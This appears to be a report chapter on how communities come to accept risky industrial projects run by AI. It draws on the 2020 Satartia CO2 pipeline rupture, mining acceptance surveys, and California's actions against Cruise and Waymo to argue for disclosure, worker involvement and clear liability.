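People who live near a plant seldom read its safety case, and companies rarely ask them whether they accept the claims in it. They still bear part of the risk, and they can sue, protest or persuade politicians to stop a project that regulators have approved. A company has a social licence to operate as long as the people it affects accept what it does. This licence is separate from legal permission, and no authority issues it.

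### A phrase from industry

Mining executive Jim Cooney often gets credit for the phrase. His *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* describes how he introduced it at a World Bank conference in March 1997, when mining companies were learning to manage the political and social risks around their projects. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) traces it further back. A Shell director used the phrase in a speech in June 1996, apparently expecting the audience to know it. The head of a British inquiry into business success recalls hearing in 1992 that "licence to operate" was already a common idea in the extractive industries.

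In an early example from December 1996, the deputy chairman of the mining company BHP said that a business needed a social licence, or broad community consent. BHP had just settled a lawsuit with landholders along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea, where its mine had caused a build-up of sediment. The deputy chairman said the company had talked to communities along the river but had not paid enough attention to the group where the sediment was worst.

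### How researchers measure acceptance

Researchers usually ask people to rate statements about a company, such as whether it treats them fairly, and calculate which answers best predict acceptance. *From metaphor to management tool* (Boutilier, Black and Thomson, 2012) describes a questionnaire tested in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States that treats a mine's social licence as a matter of degree.

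Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, followed opinion over time in an Australian mining region. People's acceptance of the mine depended on its effects on local services, the quality of their contact with company staff, and whether they thought those staff treated them fairly. All three affected acceptance through trust. People who felt fairly treated were more likely to trust the company, and people who trusted it were more likely to accept the mine.

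Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, in *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. Acceptance of mining was higher among people who thought that its benefits were fairly shared, that the industry dealt fairly with society, and that the arrangements for governing it were sound. The strength of each link varied by country, and average ratings of all three factors were fairly low.

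These surveys cannot fully separate cause from effect, because people who already like a mine may judge its procedures more favourably. They also concern mines, where residents can see the pit and may work in it. Residents have no way to judge a pressure-control AI for themselves, so fair treatment and a trusted regulator probably matter at least as much for it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

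### Companies that declare their own consent

Critics object that the term "social licence" is too vague to hold a company to anything. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on what a social licence is, whose approval counts or how much agreement is enough. The paper describes companies that claim a licence by treating objections as purely local, marginalising dissent and managing their reputation. A poor or divided community may reject a project but have no power to stop it, and the company can then mistake its silence for approval.

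Vanclay defends the concept of a social licence but would not measure it. In this view, a social licence is a metaphor for a changing relationship. Communities grant it, so a company cannot announce that it has one, and a lack of protest does not prove that it does.

A survey can mislead even if the company runs it honestly. Suppose 950 people across a county each give a pipeline 4 out of 5 for acceptability, and the 50 people in the nearest village each give it 1. The average is 3.85, which looks like comfortable support, although everyone in the village objects. Surveys are still useful for finding out who distrusts a project and why. To claim consent, a company would also have to show that people knew about the danger and had a real chance to refuse, neither of which was true at Satartia.

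### The pipeline rupture at Satartia

Satartia is a village of about 50 people in Mississippi. A pipeline owned by Denbury carried carbon dioxide at roughly 97 bar about a mile from the village centre. On the evening of 22 February 2020, after weeks of heavy rain, a landslide broke a weld in the pipe. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air and displaces oxygen. With little wind to disperse it, the gas flowed over the crest of a hill and down into the village.

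PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2022), by the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, sets out how the evening unfolded.

| Time | Denbury | Local responders |
|---|---|---|
| 7:06 p.m. | The pipeline ruptures | |
| 7:07 | The control room in Texas gets a warning of a pressure drop | Know nothing |
| 7:14 to 7:15 | Controllers close three valves remotely, and the system confirms it | A caller reports a foul smell and green fog, and they suspect chlorine |
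| 7:30 | Staff are travelling to check the valves and find the leak | They suspect carbon dioxide, see a forecast of the gas moving towards Satartia, and order an evacuation |
| 7:48 | A station manager hears about the rupture from the responders | They reach Denbury by phone |

About 200 people were evacuated or kept out of the area and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. In *Direct Testimony of Jack Willingham*, Willingham (2024), the county's emergency director, says that cars stalled on the highway with people inside because the engines lacked oxygen, and that an ambulance on its way to help stalled too. He gave this evidence for landowners opposing another pipeline, but the federal investigators also heard of engine trouble and of people who collapsed.

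Denbury's automatic monitoring detected the pressure drop within a minute. An AI that found the leak in ten seconds would have saved less than a minute, whereas a phone call to the county at 7:07 would have given responders the information 41 minutes sooner. A fixed rule could have triggered that warning automatically, marked as unconfirmed in case the drop had a harmless cause.

The responders had to guess partly because a computer model had placed Satartia outside the area that escaping gas might reach. A contractor ran the model in 2011, and Denbury used the result to decide which communities to inform. It therefore left the village out of its public awareness programme and held no drills with local responders, who were lucky to have practised for a rail accident three months before the leak. The residents' silence could not count as consent to the risk, because Denbury had never told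 them about it.

A company might now use a learned model to draw such a zone, because the model could run many more combinations of weather and terrain. It could still wrongly leave out a village, and the people there would be the least likely to notice, because the company has no reason to show them the map. Publishing the map with its assumptions would let a resident point out, for example, that cold air always settles in the valley.

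The valve record also shows why relying on automatic messages is risky. The control room received confirmation at 7:15 that all three valves were closed, but according to the investigators' timeline, one did not fully close until 10:25. An AI reading the same signal would have confidently told the county that the pipe was sealed. PHMSA thinks the release probably exceeded Denbury's estimate of 31,405 barrels because of an error in operating a valve.

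### What changed afterwards

Willingham says the operator improved its communication with the county and trained more staff to respond, so that help would be nearer. On the night of the rupture, its responder was about 40 miles away. PHMSA proposed a penalty of nearly $3.9 million and settled for about $2.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *PHMSA Issues $2.9 Million Penalty for Carbon Pipeline Rupture* (2023). Floodlight's *CO2 pipeline company draws $2.4M fine for menacing federal inspectors* reports a further proposed fine over allegations that Denbury intimidated inspectors examining work to replace the ruptured section.

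The rules changed much less. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT Proposes New Rule to Strengthen Safety Requirements for Carbon Dioxide Pipelines* (2025) set out plans to make operators train emergency responders, ensure that responders had gas detectors, communicate better with the public in an emergency, and analyse more carefully where escaping gas would go. The government never put the proposal into effect. Bill Caram of the Pipeline Safety Trust, a campaign group, told The Lever that communities should not have to depend on a company's goodwill. Some of the industry's allies also want new rules, and the Carbon Capture Coalition (2026) has written to PHMSA supporting policies for safe expansion.

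CBS News' *Colorado family farm is ground zero in a looming battle* describes a similar complaint in November 2026. A couple in Logan County live 800 feet from a gas pipeline that Tallgrass Energy converted to carry carbon dioxide. They say that nobody told them or the county's emergency managers, and that the fire department has had no training. They are suing for $14.5 million, so their account is one side of a dispute. Tallgrass replied that trained technicians monitor the system day and night, with pressure sensors and automatic shutoff valves. That may be true, but Denbury also had remote monitoring and valves, and the couple's complaint is about what people outside the control room know.

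### What people think of AI in such systems

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover residents' views on AI that controls pressure or directs an emergency response near their homes. The closest surveys cover AI in general or other uses of it, so applying their results to pressure equipment is an inference.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of 5,023 US adults surveyed felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while only 10% felt more excited than concerned. The question's wording probably made respondents think of chatbots and faked pictures rather than AI that controls valves.

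A British survey is more useful to a safety regulator because it covered control over AI. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people. Of these, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The survey covered eight specific uses, including driverless cars and cancer detection, but none in industrial plants. If people feel the same way about a nearby plant, a regulator's power to switch the AI off may reassure them more than an explanation of how it works.

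Evidence on workers is thinner. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. Most presumably used general tools such as chatbots, and control-room operators have more training and stricter procedures. The people in shipping mentioned earlier, who were open to AI advice but worried about losing their expertise, are a closer match to these operators.

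Local opposition may have little to do with whether the AI works. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems in *The AI Safety Paradox* and concluded that local harm weakens the social licence for AI. Their examples include growing opposition to data centres in the United States and Europe. The people who benefit are often not the ones harmed. For example, a controller that saves steam benefits the plant's owner, but a neighbour has little reason to welcome it if all they get is a slightly higher chance of an explosion.

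### Two driverless car companies

Driverless cars are the best-known case of AI that can injure strangers, and California has restricted two companies for different reasons.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise maintained it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators,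 and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The crash was serious, but a human driver had started it, and Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the dragging plainly on the first day. Officials who doubt a company's account of one accident have to doubt its other safety data too. A plant owner would take the same risk by reporting that the vessel stayed below its limit without mentioning that the safety filter had to override the AI for an hour.

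On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The decision did not depend on whether Waymo had been honest. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, according to the company, nobody was hurt. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

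California's decision is compatible with that record. Suppose a car meets a police roadblock once every 100,000 miles. Cars could then mishandle all 2,700 roadblocks in 270 million miles with hardly any effect on the overall injury rate, but those 2,700 matter a great deal to emergency crews. Similarly, a pressure controller's average performance doesn't show how it behaves when firefighters arrive and start closing valves by hand.

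The ban also left Waymo's cars on city streets, where they still gave more than half a million rides a week. A safety regulator could similarly restrict an AI that manages pressure, for example by withdrawing its permission to act during start-ups but leaving it in charge of steady operation.

The comparison with driverless cars has limits. Passengers choose to get in, and passers-by can film a car that behaves strangely. Nobody outside a plant can see an AI open the outlet valve, so the plant's neighbours depend much more on what the company tells them. A single pressure controller is also unlikely to collect a record as large as Waymo's.

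### What to disclose, and to whom

A company that already supplies records to its regulator could give other groups the parts they need.

| Group | What they need | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | What could escape and how far it could spread, how they will be warned, what to do, and whether AI advises, controls or protects | Exact valve positions, network details, the model itself |
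| Emergency services | Everything residents get, plus the pipe's route and size, where the shutoffs are and how they work, the full gas-spread model, and someone to phone at any hour | The AI's code and training data |
| Workers and unions | What the AI may do, its known failures and near misses, how to switch it off, and what it records about staff | Other customers' data |

Much of the emergency services' list comes from Willingham, who also asks for any model of a gas release to account for the local terrain and for its inputs and assumptions to be shared. A summary is not enough, because it would not have shown a county that Denbury's model had missed Satartia. As of 2024, Willingham had not been allowed to see the equivalent model for a pipeline proposed by the company Summit.

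Security is a good reason to withhold some of this information. A published diagram of the control network, or the address of the computer that runs the AI, could help an attacker and would be of little use to a resident. But a company can easily cite security to withhold more than it needs to. A map of how far the gas could travel would give an attacker little information beyond what the pipeline's markers already show. The county's emergency director can see the withheld information after signing a confidentiality agreement.

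Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information. A supplier may fairly protect its training method, but residents and firefighters don't need that. They need to know what the AI is allowed to do and what happens when it fails, and disclosing this wouldn't help a competitor much. If a supplier regards even the list of known failures as secret, the plant owner should at least tell its workers about those failures, because they are the first people in danger.

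Publishing more data does not necessarily inform the public. CATF's *Bringing Broader Benefits with CCS Deployment* (2025), slides from a California workshop on carbon storage, describes monitoring plans as sophisticated but hard for non-experts to follow. It suggests a central website that puts the data in context, perhaps with the help of AI. A language model could usefully translate pressure readings into plain English, but it could also wrongly describe a rising pressure as normal. An engineer should therefore approve the wording of any warning in advance. Other speakers at the workshop recommended monitoring by residents or outside experts, and a process for settling disputes that both sides agree on beforehand.

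California has turned part of this into law. The California Air Resources Board's *California Senate Bill 905 Implementation* describes a public system for tracking carbon storage projects and their compliance, along with extra requirements for detecting leaks. If an AI sets the injection rate, the same system could show when the company last changed the model and how often the fixed limits overrode its decisions.

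### Workers' part in the decision

Workers are closer to the danger than any resident and know things the developers don't. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI turned out to have no cause for worry, but a similar call at another plant could be the first sign of a fault. Even in Norway, where employees' representatives have a right to take part, companies often leave out the safety delegates, according to Lootz and colleagues.

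If workers take part before the company buys a system, they can ask for a physical switch that disconnects the AI, or for drills without it. After installation, they can usually comment only on the screen layout.

Unions also have reason to ask what the system records about their members. Abbas and colleagues trained a model to predict which operators will fail in an emergency, and a manager could use a model like it to decide whom to dismiss. Operators who expect this may stop overriding the AI or reporting their doubts, and the company would lose some of its best evidence about the AI's mistakes. An agreement not to use the records for discipline, except in cases of deliberate misconduct, would protect staff and help preserve that evidence.

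### Who answers for harm

People are unlikely to accept a risk if nobody will pay for the harm it causes. The operator usually pays when a pipe bursts, and using an AI should not change that. If the operator blames the model's supplier and the supplier blames the operator's data, an injured neighbour could spend years working out whom to sue. It would be fairer for the operator to pay first and then recover the money from the supplier.

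Carbon dioxide storage is harder because the gas may outlast the company storing it. Handler, Littlefield and colleagues (2024), in *Locked Up for the Long Term*, found that 35 of 113 US projects had developers with no meaningful operating history, although developers' duties can last more than 50 years. Some states have agreed to take over the liability after a site closes. Opponents call this a moral hazard, since a company that can hand over its liability has less reason to choose and run its site carefully.

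Handler and colleagues consider that worry overblown. Permits are strict, the handover comes decades after injection ends, and a state can refuse it if the operator supplied poor information. They suggest that a fee of less than $0.10 per tonne would cover monitoring and any repairs. A site storing a million tonnes a year for 30 years would pay at most $3 million, less than the $3.9 million that officials estimate the Satartia rupture cost. The comparison suggests that the fee leaves little margin for a bad accident, although a slow underground leak differs from a burst pipe and many sites would pay into the same fund. The Carbon Capture Coalition, which wants more storage built, supported the research.

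California is more cautious and plans to require at least 100 years of financial responsibility. If an AI chose the injection rates, a state could also make the handover depend on a complete record of the models used. Without that record, taxpayers might become responsible for a site whose pressure history nobody can explain.

### Does approval create acceptance or depend on it?

There is some evidence that official approval helps create public acceptance. Stuart and colleagues write that the judgements of governments and courts strongly influence what other people think, and the national mining surveys are consistent with this. Most residents can't assess a neural network, so they have to rely on somebody who can.

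But a permit can be of little use where people distrust the process behind it, because politicians can change the law it rests on. Iowa's regulators approved Summit's carbon dioxide pipeline in 2024. In 2025, after a long campaign by landowners, neighbouring South Dakota banned the use of compulsory purchase for such pipelines. Beamer (2026) reports in *What's Next for Summit's Carbon 'Pipeline to Nowhere'?* that the project's legal status was still unresolved that September. In Logan County, officials responded to the dispute over the converted pipeline with a moratorium on new carbon storage activity.

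Regulators should not approve only what is popular. A town may welcome a dangerous plant because it needs the jobs, or reject a safe one because of an accident elsewhere. Whether the pressure in a vessel can exceed 110 bar does not depend on anyone's opinion, and a regulator who changed the answer to suit the public would soon lose people's trust.

A regulator can still require much of what residents want, because it makes them safer whether or not they approve of the project. A county can evacuate people sooner if it has seen the gas-spread model, has practised with the operator and receives an automatic warning. For an AI that controls pressure near homes, the permit could require all three before the system is switched on, including a drill in which the AI gives a wrong answer and the county has to discover the error by phone.
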